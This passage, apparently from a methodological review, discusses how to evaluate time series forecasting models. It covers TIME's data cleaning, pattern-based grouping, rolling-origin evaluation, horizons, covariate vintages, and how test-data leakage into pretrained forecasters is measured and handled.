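3. It looks for white noise, which is a series whose values have no correlation with earlier values. The program applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for such correlations, over 10 and 20 steps. If neither result is significant at the 5% level, it flags the series as unpredictable.
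4. It removes extreme outliers. Around each point it computes the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. If the point lies more than nine interquartile ranges from the median, the program replaces it with the last valid value.
5. It flags pairs of variables whose correlation exceeds a set limit.

Human reviewers check the flags and decide what to delete, with advice from Gemini 3 Pro, a language model. They can treat the same statistic differently in different fields. If the free spaces in several car parks rise and fall together, some of the series are probably redundant. Economic indicators may correlate just as strongly, but the reviewers would keep them because a model should be able to handle the links between them. The process produced 50 datasets and 98 tasks, where a task is one dataset with one horizon.

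### What cleaning removes

Cleaning the data is useful because a broken sensor that reports 99,999 degrees for an hour can dominate a model's average error and hide everything else about its performance. But users' data will contain faults and odd stretches too, and each of TIME's filters can remove something real.

The rule about series that barely change affects slow-selling products. If a spare part sells between zero and four units a day, its sales series has at most five different values, so the program always flags it. Retailers and manufacturers hold many such parts and use forecasts to decide how many to stock. The reviewers can overrule the flag, but the suite starts with a bias against these series.

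Removing white noise series leaves a suite unable to detect models that forecast patterns where there are none. Nobody can predict the ups and downs of white noise, so the right forecast is a constant average with an accurate range around it. The Ljung–Box test may also flag as white noise some series whose variability is predictable even though their level is not, such as many daily stock returns. Probabilistic forecasts of these series could still be valuable.

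The outlier filter is lenient for most data. For normally distributed values, nine interquartile ranges are about 12 standard deviations. The bakery sells 500 bagels a day on average with a standard deviation of 80, so the filter would replace only values above about 1,470 bagels. The filter is much stricter for series that usually vary little but occasionally jump. Suppose an electricity price has a local median of $50 and an interquartile range of $10. The filter then replaces every price above $140, even if the price really reached $2,000 during a heatwave. TIME includes electricity prices from several markets, and these spikes often matter most to electricity buyers.

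As Qiao and colleagues describe it, the filter runs over the whole series, so it can also change the values the models must forecast. A model that correctly forecast the $2,000 price would then get a large error. Testers could avoid this by keeping the original values alongside the cleaned ones and scoring the models on both. If a model does well only on the cleaned values, it is brittle in a way that testing only on cleaned data would have hidden.

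### Grouping series by pattern

Qiao and colleagues also changed how a suite reports its results. They describe each series by seven features and turn each feature into a 0 or a 1, which gives 128 possible codes.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trend strength | How large the trend is compared with the remainder |
| Trend linearity | The slope of the straight-line part of the trend |
| Seasonal strength | How large the seasonal part is compared with the remainder |
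| Seasonal correlation | How closely the cycles resemble one another |
| Remainder autocorrelation | Whether one remainder value helps to predict the next |
| Complexity | Spectral entropy of the whole series |
| Stationarity | Whether a standard test finds the series stationary |

Each of the first six features gets a 1 if it is above the median of all series in the suite, and stationarity is already a yes-or-no result. A tester can then compare the models only on series with strong seasonality, or only on those with a particular seven-digit code, across every domain and frequency. The tester can also see which codes have few series and look for more data to fill those gaps.

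Results broken down by pattern show differences between models that the overall ranking does not. Chronos-2 was the most accurate model on stationary series, but TimesFM-2.5 beat it on non-stationary ones. Toto ranked third on non-stationary series and sixth on stationary ones. Most models had a relative error of around 0.7 when seasonality was weak but differed much more when it was strong, so strongly seasonal data are more useful for separating good models from weak ones.

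The codes are only a rough description of each series. "Strong" means stronger than the median series in this suite, so adding datasets can change a series' code even if the series stays the same. The measure of linearity is signed, so a steep, steady decline will usually get a 0, the same code as no trend. The features also overlap. Seasonal strength has a correlation of 0.68 with seasonal correlation and −0.66 with complexity.

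Qiao and colleagues defend the median split by showing that the two halves differ by 1.5 to 3 standard deviations on each feature. This is weak support, because splitting any bell-shaped variable at its median puts the halves about 2.6 standard deviations apart, even if the variable is unrelated to forecasting. The differences in model rankings are better evidence that the features matter.

A more basic limit is that the codes describe a series but not its causes. When the shop moves its promotions from Saturday to Wednesday, its sales still have one high day and six ordinary ones each week. The periods before and after the move, measured separately, would have almost the same features, but the model that had learned to expect high sales on Saturdays fails after the move. A suite could include all 128 codes and still contain no dataset in which promotions change weekday.

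### When many datasets count as few

TIME's 50 datasets are not all independent of one another. Thirteen of them, which account for 39 of the 98 tasks, come from Australia's Integrated Marine Observing System. They record currents, temperature, salinity and water quality, mostly in Australian coastal waters. Some of the hourly datasets are averaged or thinned versions of records that the suite also includes at intervals of minutes.

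A standard formula shows how much such overlap can matter. If a model's errors have the same correlation ρ between every pair of n datasets, their average is only as reliable as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent datasets. With 13 datasets and a correlation of 0.5, that is 13/7, or fewer than two. The true correlation among the marine datasets is unknown, but a model that handles tides badly would probably do badly on many of them.

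The imbalance is different, and larger, when each series counts equally, as in the results by pattern. TIME includes the average, minimum and maximum processor use of 1,559 machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. These 4,677 series make up about 70% of the suite's roughly 6,600. The medians that separate "strong" from "weak" features therefore mostly reflect cloud servers, as do many of the comparisons between models. Qiao and colleagues found that the rankings by pattern did not match the overall ranking, and left open which level of averaging is right. The weight of the Azure data probably explains part of the mismatch.

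Popular domains dominate test suites because cloud operators, power grids and marine sensors record large amounts of data automatically, and some of their owners publish it. Hospitals and small businesses publish much less. Suite builders can limit how many series they take from one source, but they can't give more weight to data they don't have. A hospital choosing a model may learn more from a small suite of medical series than from a large general one.

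Reusing datasets across suites creates a similar problem, because it makes agreement between suites less informative. Qiao and colleagues observe that recent suites, including fev-bench, mostly assemble data that others had already released. Models may also have seen these data in training. M4 and a set of records from electricity transformers appear both in GIFT-Eval and in the experiment by Roque and colleagues, so a model that happens to suit those data would look good in both.

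New datasets have drawbacks too. Fewer people have checked them for errors, and data that look real may be simulated. Three of TIME's datasets, two on deliveries and one on factory machines, are simulations. Goktas and colleagues also expect that developers will eventually train on their new datasets, which would then no longer be new to the models.

Still, agreement between suites with mostly separate data is stronger evidence. TIME and TempusBench share few datasets, and both place TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 among their five most accurate models for forecasting single series, though in a different order. But their results for Sundial, another pretrained forecaster, differ widely. In TIME, its error was 24% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. In TempusBench, it came last of 53 models and won only 3% of its comparisons, while the seasonal naive forecast won 29%. Different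 datasets alone could hardly produce such a gap. The two teams more likely ran the model differently, so testers who get an extreme result should check their setup before they attribute it to the data.

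## Setting tasks that match real use

Once testers have a dataset, they have to decide when each forecast starts, how far ahead it runs and what information the model gets. These choices can make a test on the same bakery sales data easy, hard or meaningless.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

The baker forecasts the coming week every Sunday evening, so a realistic test repeats that routine on past data, a method called rolling-origin evaluation. The tester hides all sales after the first Sunday, collects seven daily forecasts from the model and records the errors. The tester then adds that week's actual sales to the history, which moves the forecast origin to the next Sunday, and repeats the process.

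| Forecast origin (Sunday evening) | Sales history the model gets | Days it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Up to 3 May | 4–10 May |
| 10 May | Up to 10 May | 11–17 May |
| 17 May | Up to 17 May | 18–24 May |
| 24 May | Up to 24 May | 25–31 May |

The four origins give 28 errors, four for each number of days ahead. A single split would use only the first row, so if 4 May was a public holiday, the error on that day would be the only measure of one-day-ahead accuracy. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, warn that errors from a single origin may reflect patterns found only in that stretch of the data. Forecasting all 28 days from 3 May would also give 28 errors, but the baker never forecasts four weeks ahead.

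The tester also decides whether to refit the model at each origin or only give it the new sales as input. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually refit classical methods at every origin but retrain machine learning models only occasionally. The test should follow the schedule the user will use. A zero-shot forecaster has nothing to refit, but it and its competitors should all get the latest sales at each origin.

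*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) used a larger timetable, with 48 origins seven days apart, a 30-day horizon and 38 houses. This gave 54,720 forecasts per model, which the researchers scored separately for the next day, the first week and the whole 30 days. But every origin fell on a Sunday, so the next-day score covers only Mondays. The windows overlap, and most days appear in four or five of them. The test period has room for only 11 separate 30-day windows, so the 48 origins provide less independent evidence than 48 separate windows would. In TIME, Qiao and colleagues avoid this overlap by moving the origin forward a full horizon at each step, as in the bakery's timetable.

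### When the timetable changes the winner

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compared models for forecasting PM10, the concentration of small particles in the air, at one air-quality station in Elche, Spain. With a single split, XGBoost, a machine learning method built from decision trees, looked better at every horizon than repeating the latest value. With rolling origins, the classical method SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon.

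Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, tested whether this happened at only one station. They forecast PM10 up to seven days ahead at 425 European and 365 US stations, using XGBoost, SARIMA and a baseline that repeats the latest value. In one version of the test, they fitted each model once, on the first 75% of the history before the test period. In the other, they refitted the models every month. Both versions used the same test dates, yet the most accurate model differed between them on most horizons at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the US ones. When they reran the comparison for Elche itself with another version of its data, the most accurate model did not differ on most horizons.

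Many of these changes of winner probably matter little, because the models were often nearly equal in accuracy. A significance test found a difference at only 83 of the 425 European stations. Still, a buyer choosing one model should test it with the refitting schedule they plan to use.

The choice of dates affected the rankings almost as much as the version of the test. Monahan and da Silva measured disagreement between rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. Switching between the two versions of the test gave 0.80 in Europe. Moving the refitting dates by 15 days while scoring the same forecasts gave 0.23, but a similar shift that also changed the scored dates gave 0.72. They used one origin a month for two years, so about 24 origins per station were not enough to produce a stable ranking.

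### New series as well as new dates

Rolling the origin tests a model on new dates, but a bakery chain that opens new shops also needs forecasts for shops that were not in the training data. To test this, one can train the model on the earlier sales of 70 shops and score its forecasts of later sales at 30 others. The model still gets the recent sales of each of those 30 shops as input.

Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared splitting data across both time and series with splitting by time alone. They used each method to choose among ten neural network designs on 11 datasets. When 30% of the series were new at the final test, the models chosen by splitting across both had average relative errors of 0.857 to 0.877, depending on the variant, compared with 0.883 for splitting by time alone. When the final test had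 no new series, splitting by time alone did best, with an error of 0.849 compared with 0.859 to 0.871. Splitting by time alone also gave the closest estimate of the final error in both cases.

These differences are small, and one dataset of 21 weather series accounts for much of the gap in the case with new series. Without it, the best variant's lead over splitting by time alone shrinks from 0.026 to 0.009. The results therefore only modestly support Cerqueira and colleagues' advice to choose the split based on whether the model will be used on new series.

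### How many windows to use

Each additional window (an origin and the period forecast from it) requires another round of forecasts and, for some methods, another round of training. Shchur and colleagues limit this computation in fev-bench by using fewer windows for datasets with more series.

| Series in the dataset | Windows |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Up to 20 |
| 10 to 2,000 | Up to 10 |
| More than 2,000 | 1 |

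For a horizon of H steps, the rule also requires at least 2H + 1 past observations before the first window. The table allows ten windows for one solar power dataset with 137 series, but the dataset covers only 52 weeks. With a 13-week horizon, the first 27 weeks must serve as history, and the remaining 25 can fit only one window.

The rule exists because a dataset with few series needs many origins to produce a reliable average, while thousands of series produce plenty of errors from a single origin. But more series can't fully replace more origins, because all the series in one window share the same weather, holidays and economic news. The daily task from the M5 retail contest has 30,490 series and one 28-day window. If the errors in that window had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, they would provide about as much information as ten independent series, by the formula for overlapping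 datasets.

Testing on a single window affects retail most. Seven of fev-bench's 20 retail tasks, including all three M5 tasks, have only one window, so their results can't show whether a model that did well in one month would also do well in the weeks before Christmas. A retailer could check this with little compute by testing forecasts for a few hundred products, starting from many different dates.

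### Horizons that serve a decision

Researchers working on long-range forecasting have often used the same horizons for every dataset, up to 720 steps. Qiao and colleagues object that this ignores what the forecasts are for. 720 steps of hourly data cover 30 days, which could be useful for planning power plant maintenance, but 720 steps of monthly data cover 60 years.

A fixed horizon can make a test meaningless, as it can with exchange rates. Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, had a published mean squared error of 1.447 when predicting daily exchange rates 720 steps ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues found that repeating the last known rate gives an error of 0.817. The original comparison left out this baseline, as did at least eight later papers using the same data. Economists would expect this result because a market price should already reflect public information,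 so its past should reveal little about its future. A later model, FiLM, had a published error of 0.727, but five attempts to reproduce it gave errors between 1.100 and 1.491.

Even when a long horizon is reasonable, an unsuitable baseline can make the test misleading. The Informer paper compared its model on hourly electricity data with a version of ARIMA that can't represent daily or weekly cycles. Hewamalage and colleagues added those cycles to ARIMA. When forecasting electricity consumption 960 hours ahead, this version had a mean squared error of 0.433, compared with 0.582 for Informer and 1.370 for the original ARIMA.

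It is better to base the horizon on the decision the forecast will inform. Suppose the baker orders flour every Sunday evening and it arrives after closing on Wednesday. Each order has to last from Thursday through the following Wednesday. The horizon is therefore ten days, but only days 4 to 10 matter, because flour already in the shop must cover the first three. The tester should score total sales over those seven days, since forecasting 20 bagels too many on Thursday and 20 too few on Friday would not affect the flour order. Both errors would matter if the baker used the forecast to decide how many bagels to bake each morning.

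The horizon also depends on when data arrive. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole current day. It can't run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five don't see its forecast until the day it predicts.

Suites can only approximate the details of real use. For TIME, Qiao and colleagues chose horizons using domain knowledge and a language model, giving frequently recorded data three horizons and other data one. Shchur and colleagues avoid repeating the same data with several horizons, because those tasks are correlated. They keep the original horizon for competition data, but for most other datasets they set it by frequency, such as 28 steps for daily data and 13 for weekly data. A shop that reorders milk every morning would learn more from the next-day errors alone than from errors averaged over 28 days.

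### What was known at the forecast origin

Nakamura (2026), in *TimesFM-3 turns the forecast cutoff into an API boundary*, points out that a covariate needs two timestamps, one for the time it describes and one for when it became available. Suppose the bakery sells 500 bagels on a dry day and 350 on a rainy one, and the model weights these figures by the chance of rain. It rains on Thursday and the bakery sells 350. The bakery's database now holds three records about Thursday's weather.

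| Record for Thursday | Became available | Sales forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of rain | Sunday noon | 470 | 120 |
| 90% chance of rain | Wednesday noon | 365 | 15 |
| Rain observed | Thursday night | 350 | 0 |

Only the 20% forecast existed on Sunday evening, so the true error of the sales forecast is 120 bagels. If the tester later retrieves the newest record of Thursday's weather, the measured error disappears. The tester therefore has to request the newest record that was available at the forecast origin. The same applies to promotion plans, which staff may edit after the forecast. Nakamura recommends saving the exact inputs with every live forecast, then rebuilding some old forecasts to check that the inputs still match.

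Sometimes no outside forecast of a covariate exists, and the model has to produce its own. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three real tasks in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*. They gave each pretrained forecaster its own median forecast of the covariates as if those values were known. Its forecasts of the target were worse, and their ranges contained the actual value less often, than when it forecast all the series together. Passing on the uncertainty in the covariates recovered much of the loss, but not all.

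Past values can change too. Suppose a statistics office reports in April that the economy grew by 0.3% in March, then in June revises the figure to −0.1%. A backtest with an origin in April must use 0.3%, because using −0.1% would reveal a downturn that nobody had yet measured. Economists call each dated version of the data a vintage. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) describes the common shortcut of using the latest vintage for all origins as "pseudo-real-time" evaluation. fev-bench does this with FRED-MD, a database of monthly US economic indicators, using the August 2025 vintage for all 20 windows.

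It is unclear how often testing on revised rather than original data changes which model wins. *Forecasting in the Fog* compared inflation forecasts on both kinds of data, and in both cases the random walk forecast stayed competitive with seven more complex methods at short and medium horizons. *MACROCAST* (2026) introduces a pretrained forecaster whose training used only simulated series and original vintages. In a test on original vintages, it beat a simple autoregressive model on about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and did at least as well as Chronos-2. This shows that a model can do well without revised data, but the test did not measure how much revisions inflate other models' scores.

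The tester must also choose which version of the outcome to score against, as Kandula and Shaman did with the CDC's flu figures. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes labelling each forecast with the vintage, or version of the data, that it is meant to predict. A bond trader may need the first release because markets react to it, while a central bank may care more about the revised figure.

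Preparing the data can also leak future information into the forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues showed this with a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus random noise, so no method can reliably beat repeating the latest value. They split the series into slow and fast components and forecast each one. When they split it at each origin, using only earlier data, the root mean squared error was 5.65, compared with 3.46 for repeating the latest value. When they split the whole series once at the start, the error fell to 3.12, because the slow components contained information about later values. Testers can use a random walk to check their own procedure. If a model clearly beats repeating the latest value over many origins, future information is probably leaking into its forecasts.

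When testing forecasts of events, the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 uses only questions whose answers are already known, including whether a second bakery will open on a street before 2030. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that at least 10% of the questions in one existing set were trivial for this kind of reason. The tester can avoid the problem by including only questions whose deadline has passed.

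### How much covariates and related series help

Shchur and colleagues measured how much covariates help by running the same models with and without them on the 42 fev-bench tasks whose covariates change over time. They also used 35 tasks with several target series to test whether forecasting related series together, such as a bakery's bagel and coffee sales, improves the forecasts. The skill score below is roughly the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

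| Model | Added information | Skill without it | Skill with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Covariates | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| TabPFN-TS | Covariates | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Related series | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Toto-1.0 | Related series | 54.1% | 54.7% |

Covariates reduced the remaining error by about 10% for Chronos-2 and 13% for TabPFN-TS, while forecasting related series together reduced it by only about 1%. One likely reason is that many of the covariates, such as next week's promotions, describe the period being forecast, whereas related series provide only past values. A suite without covariates would therefore underrate these two models for a retailer that plans its promotions in advance.

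Some of the gain may come from information that users would not have. The three tasks on European electricity demand treat the weather as known in advance but take it from Renewables.ninja, a service that reconstructs past weather. Rerunning them with the weather forecasts that were available at the start of each forecast period would show how much of the gain remains.

Related series may contain more useful information than the small gain from using them suggests. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, simple statistical models found links between series that pretrained forecasters missed.

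## Keeping the test data out of training

Even if a tester gives a model only what was known at the forecast origin, the model may have learned the answers during training. Testers can easily prevent this when they train the model themselves, such as one fitted to a single bakery's sales. But developers train pretrained forecasters long before the test, often on data from the same public archives that supply the test suites. Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, in which the training data include the test series itself, from indirect leakage, in which the training data include other series that moved together with the test series during the test period.

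### Reused and renamed datasets

Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets used to train or test 22 pretrained forecasters. For each model, they recorded whether its developers had pretrained on a dataset, split it by date into training and test parts, or reserved it for zero-shot tests. They found 401 datasets. No dataset had been reserved for testing by every team, and only about 24 (6%) had never been used to train any of the models.

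Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on the Australian Electricity Demand dataset from the Monash archive, Moirai was both trained and tested on it, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. A comparison of Lag-Llama and Chronos on this dataset could therefore unfairly favour Lag-Llama.

Checking names is not enough to find overlaps. The Monash archive's Elecdemand dataset is a subset of its Australian data with every value divided by 1,000. Datasets with the same name can also differ in content. The Monash archive and the GluonTS collection both have ride-share data for 2015 and cite the same source, but one contains Lyft rides and the other Uber rides.

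Solar power data are harder still to follow, because several collections took different parts of the same source and resampled them.

| Collection | Area | Frequency | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos training data | All US states | 5 minutes, hourly | Pretraining Chronos |
| Monash archive | Alabama | 10 minutes, weekly | Pretraining Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, hourly, daily, weekly | Testing |

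The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the connection and excluded the solar data as a precaution. Sundial's developers say they excluded any overlap with GIFT-Eval but do not list the datasets they removed. To check such a claim, a tester would have to compare the data values directly and allow for rescaling, resampling and filled gaps.

### Correlated series from the test period

Suppose roadworks close a street in March, and a bakery and the café next door both lose half their customers for two weeks. A developer trains a model on the café's sales for the whole year, and a tester then uses it to forecast the bakery's sales from the first day of the roadworks. If the bakery's recent sales resemble the café's at that point, the model can continue them the way the café's sales continued. It will then forecast the slump well, even though its training data included none of the bakery's sales.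 In real use, the model could not have been trained on the café's later sales, because they would not exist yet.

Meyer and colleagues report an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) that measured this effect on public transport in Madrid. Two models forecast metro ridership in 2024, and neither was trained on that data. The first model was trained on bus, road and train series that ended before the test period, and the second on the same series extended to the end of that period. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, a reduction of 43%. Conditions were close to the most favorable possible for leakage, because nearly all the training series were highly correlated with metro ridership.

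Meyer and colleagues ran their own experiment on the stock market crash of early 2020 to test whether the effect holds in a more mixed training set. They trained a small neural network from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei 225. The index data ended in December 2019 in one version and in December 2020 in the other. Both versions forecast the S&P 500 index for 2020, which was in neither training set. The leaked 2020 data made up only about 1,600 of 205,000 observations.

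Up to 1 May, the average error over ten runs was about 190 points for the version with 2020 data and 217 for the version without. The version with 2020 data did better in eight of the ten runs, by up to 37%. After 1 May the averages were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3, which suggests the advantage came from the crash.

The evidence is weaker than eight wins out of ten may suggest. All ten runs forecast the same crash and differed only in their random seeds. If both versions were equally good, the one with 2020 data would still win at least eight runs about 5% of the time. The researchers also tuned that version on index data from the second half of 2020 and the other on data from the second half of 2019, so some of the gain may come from the choice of settings. Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained forecasters to be more susceptible because they can memorize more, but they did not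 test any.

### How much leakage raises scores

GIFT-Eval compares an existing Moirai model, whose training data overlapped slightly with the benchmark's test data, with a version trained for the comparison without the overlap. In Meyer and colleagues' summary of the results, the average percentage error of the model with the overlap was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. The average advantage grew with model size, from 4 points for the small model to 34 for the large one.

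These figures are uncertain. The two models had different training collections, so leakage was not the only difference between them. The summary lists identical errors for two datasets at two horizons each, probably because of a copying mistake. The averages include these repeated values. On one taxi dataset, the leaked model was worse at the medium horizon in all three sizes.

A newer study, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati's *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), found a much smaller effect using daily rainfall records from the United States. Chronos's training data includes some of the rain gauges but not others nearby in the same network. The researchers matched 299 of 300 test windows to the training files day by day. They compared Chronos's loss on these windows with its loss on windows from the other gauges in the same years. Chronos is trained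 to minimize this loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to what actually happened.

All four sizes of Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on than on the others. So did five models whose published training data do not list those gauges, which suggests that these gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put an upper limit of 5% to 6% on the advantage from training on a gauge. A 5% advantage would mean giving about 10% more probability to the observed values.

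The limit covers only the benefit of having seen the exact series. The gauges outside the training data recorded many of the same storms as the gauges in it, so both groups may have benefited from indirect leakage. The study was also small and could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

The effect may be small partly because Chronos was rarely trained on the same data twice. Yang and colleagues estimate that its training covered each day of a gauge's record about once and almost never included a complete test window. To test how much repetition matters, they continued training six models on rainfall data that contained copies of chosen windows. Exact copies began to improve forecasts measurably after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except for the small Moirai model, which showed no effect even after 320. Only TimesFM clearly benefited from both near-copies, starting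 at 40 exposures, and blends of the chosen windows with other series, starting at 20.

The result for Moirai does not necessarily contradict the earlier comparison, in which the small version gained least. The large version seemed to benefit most from leakage, but it remains untested on the planted data because Yang and colleagues could not get it to train stably.

### Clean training collections and fresh datasets

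Suite builders can tell developers which data to train on, as GIFT-Eval does with its paired training corpus. But nobody can force developers to comply, and Meyer and colleagues argue that the restriction would also keep useful data out of training.

A separate training corpus does not prevent indirect leakage if its series cover the same period as the tests. Meyer and colleagues give a possible example from the Monash archive, where the test period for Melbourne pedestrian counts falls at the end of April 2020 and the Melbourne weather data run until May 2021. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all use both datasets. Nobody has measured whether the weather data helped them forecast the pedestrian counts.

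TIME and TempusBench instead use new datasets, but this protection lasts only until developers train on them. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) calls this "short-lived validity" and adds that some contamination may be impossible to identify, because many developers do not publish their training data. Even a dataset that no test suite has used before can cover the same years as series in the training data. In *It's TIME* (2026), Qiao and colleagues warn that some information may leak even between datasets from separate periods, because time series depend strongly on their own past.

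Meyer and colleagues therefore want every test observation to be later than the newest training data of any model compared. That would close both routes, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) argue in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* that a model may still have an advantage in a domain it knows well.

### Replacing leaked scores

fev-bench leaves developers free to train on any data but requires them to report overlaps. For each task, they must state whether the model trained on any part of the dataset at the same frequency. This includes the earlier part that the model receives as input.

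When a model's training data overlaps with a task, Shchur and colleagues replace its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest pretrained forecaster without any overlap when they released the suite. They had considered simply dropping the task. Dropping it only for the affected model would make the models' scores incomparable, because they would come from different sets of tasks. The suite would shrink with each new submission that reported an overlap if they dropped the task for every model.

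In their results, the rule replaced 28% of the scores for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5, 8% each for Toto-1.0 and FlowState, and 1% for TiRex. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS had no reported overlap. As a check, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks with a reported overlap for any other model. The ranking of the remaining models did not change.

Substituting Chronos-Bolt's results on overlapping tasks raises the average error of a more accurate model and lowers that of a less accurate one. Suppose Chronos-Bolt has a relative error of 0.60 on every task, and another model reports overlaps on 28 of 100 tasks. If that model's relative error is 0.50 on every task, the substitution raises its average to 0.53, using the geometric mean as fev-bench does. If its error is 0.70, the substitution lowers its average to 0.67. Developers of strong models therefore have a reason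 not to train on the test data, but also a reason not to report it if they did.

The self-reporting rule depends on developers being honest and knowing what their training data contain, which is hard to tell when datasets change names. It also ignores indirect leakage. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public suite today, because there is no reliable automatic detection yet.

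### The same data at another frequency

Chronos's training data include hourly solar output, and GIFT-Eval tests forecasts of daily and weekly solar output. Researchers disagree about whether this overlap counts as leakage. It does not under fev-bench's rule, and the developers of TiRex and TimesFM also treat data at different frequencies as practically independent.

Meyer and colleagues count training on a test series at a different frequency as indirect leakage, for two reasons. First, versions of a series at different frequencies remain highly correlated when their timestamps are matched. Second, if a pretrained forecaster can learn the broad pattern of a series, as its developers hope, it should recognize that pattern at any frequency. Moirai-MoE and FlowState are designed to use such similarities between frequencies.

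The hourly data contain the daily answers, since each day's output is the sum of 24 hourly values, but a model has to connect the two versions to benefit. Chronos takes up to 512 steps as input, which is about three weeks of hourly data or 17 months of daily data. An hourly training input therefore never covers a whole summer and winter, as a daily test input would. This makes direct recall less likely, though the model could still learn something useful about the period.

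Whether training on a series at one frequency improves forecasts at another may depend on the model. In Yang and colleagues' study, TimesFM clearly benefited from planted near-copies and Chronos did not, but those near-copies had the same frequency as the originals. A direct test would pretrain two copies of a model, with the hourly version of a test series in only one training set, and compare their daily forecasts. Until someone runs such a test, suites could report scores under both rules. For Chronos on GIFT-Eval's solar data, fev-bench's rule would exclude only the hourly test, while the stricter rule would exclude all four frequencies.

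### Training only on private and synthetic data

Developers can also train without any public data. In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained several neural networks on 1.58 billion sales series from Amazon's retail businesses and on artificial series made from trends, cycles and random variation. They then tested the networks on 15 public datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions.

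Two classical approaches, ARIMA and a combination of simple statistical models, had the lowest errors on 11 of the 15 datasets. Overall, the statistical models beat the best pretrained forecasters by 8.2% on a measure of probabilistic accuracy and by 20% on one of point accuracy. This comparison left out TimesFM, which had been trained on M4.

TimesFM's results are consistent with leakage. On M4's monthly, quarterly and yearly series, its probabilistic error was 21% to 31% lower than that of the better statistical method. On the corresponding M3 series, its error ranged from 6% lower to 3% higher. This is only suggestive, because the two competitions use different series and TimesFM may suit those in M4 better for other reasons.

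Private training data make direct leakage unlikely, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Training on retail sales may prepare networks poorly for forecasting the economic and industrial series in the competitions, so their weak performance could come from the narrow training data as well as from the absence of leakage. Adding the artificial series reduced one network's probabilistic error by 7%, which suggests the mix of training data matters. Outsiders also cannot inspect a private collection to confirm that it contains no test data.

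### Auditing a finished model

If a developer does not disclose the training data, a tester can look for signs of exposure in the model itself. A low error is not a reliable sign, because a smooth series with a strong cycle is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead measure how easily a model adapts to a dataset. They fine-tune it briefly and record how much its error falls and how far its parameters move. The ratio is its adaptation efficiency:

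efficiency = relative fall in error / distance moved by the parameters

If the error falls by 20% while the parameters move by 2 units, the efficiency is 0.10. A high value may mean that the model had already been trained on the data, or that the data are easy to learn. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement with four reference models that were not pretrained on time series, whose efficiency should also be high if the data are easy. If a reference model's parameters move by 4 units for the same fall in error, its efficiency is 0.05, half that of the audited model. A simple classifier turns these comparisons into a risk score, and the audit flags a dataset only if its score is higher than that of every clean dataset used for calibration.

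Li and colleagues tested the audit on six pretrained forecasting models and 137 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which it correctly identifies contaminated and clean datasets, was 0.603, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The audit outperformed the ten methods they adapted from research on language models, but its accuracy was too low to settle whether a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

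Some of the apparent errors may come from incorrect labels. Li and colleagues labelled a dataset as contaminated if official documents listed it in the model's training data, and as clean otherwise, so they counted undocumented exposure as clean. They also labelled Chronos as exposed to daily solar data, although Meyer and colleagues found only 5-minute and hourly versions in its training data. Their labels thus follow the stricter view, which counts training on the same data at a different frequency as exposure.

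They then applied the audit to TIME, a suite built after the six models were released. The audit classified 97.3% of the 300 model-dataset combinations as clean. Li and colleagues take this as support for the claim that TIME is fresh, but an audit that seldom flags anything would give the same result. If the audit also cleared 97.3% of the clean datasets in the main experiment, a balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that it caught only about 23% of the contaminated ones.

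Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with four simpler detectors based on a model's loss. None could distinguish the rain gauges in Chronos's training data from those outside it. But all four almost perfectly identified windows that the researchers had shown the model 320 times. So the detectors work, but only after far more repetition than the real training data provided. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) accordingly warns that a detector's failure neither proves contamination nor guarantees a clean zero-shot test.

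Some forecasters, such as TabPFN-TS, are built on models for tabular data. Researchers who audit these models have also moved from testing individual records to testing whole datasets. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that tests on single records do little better than guessing when the training collection is very large.

### Language models that remember the answers

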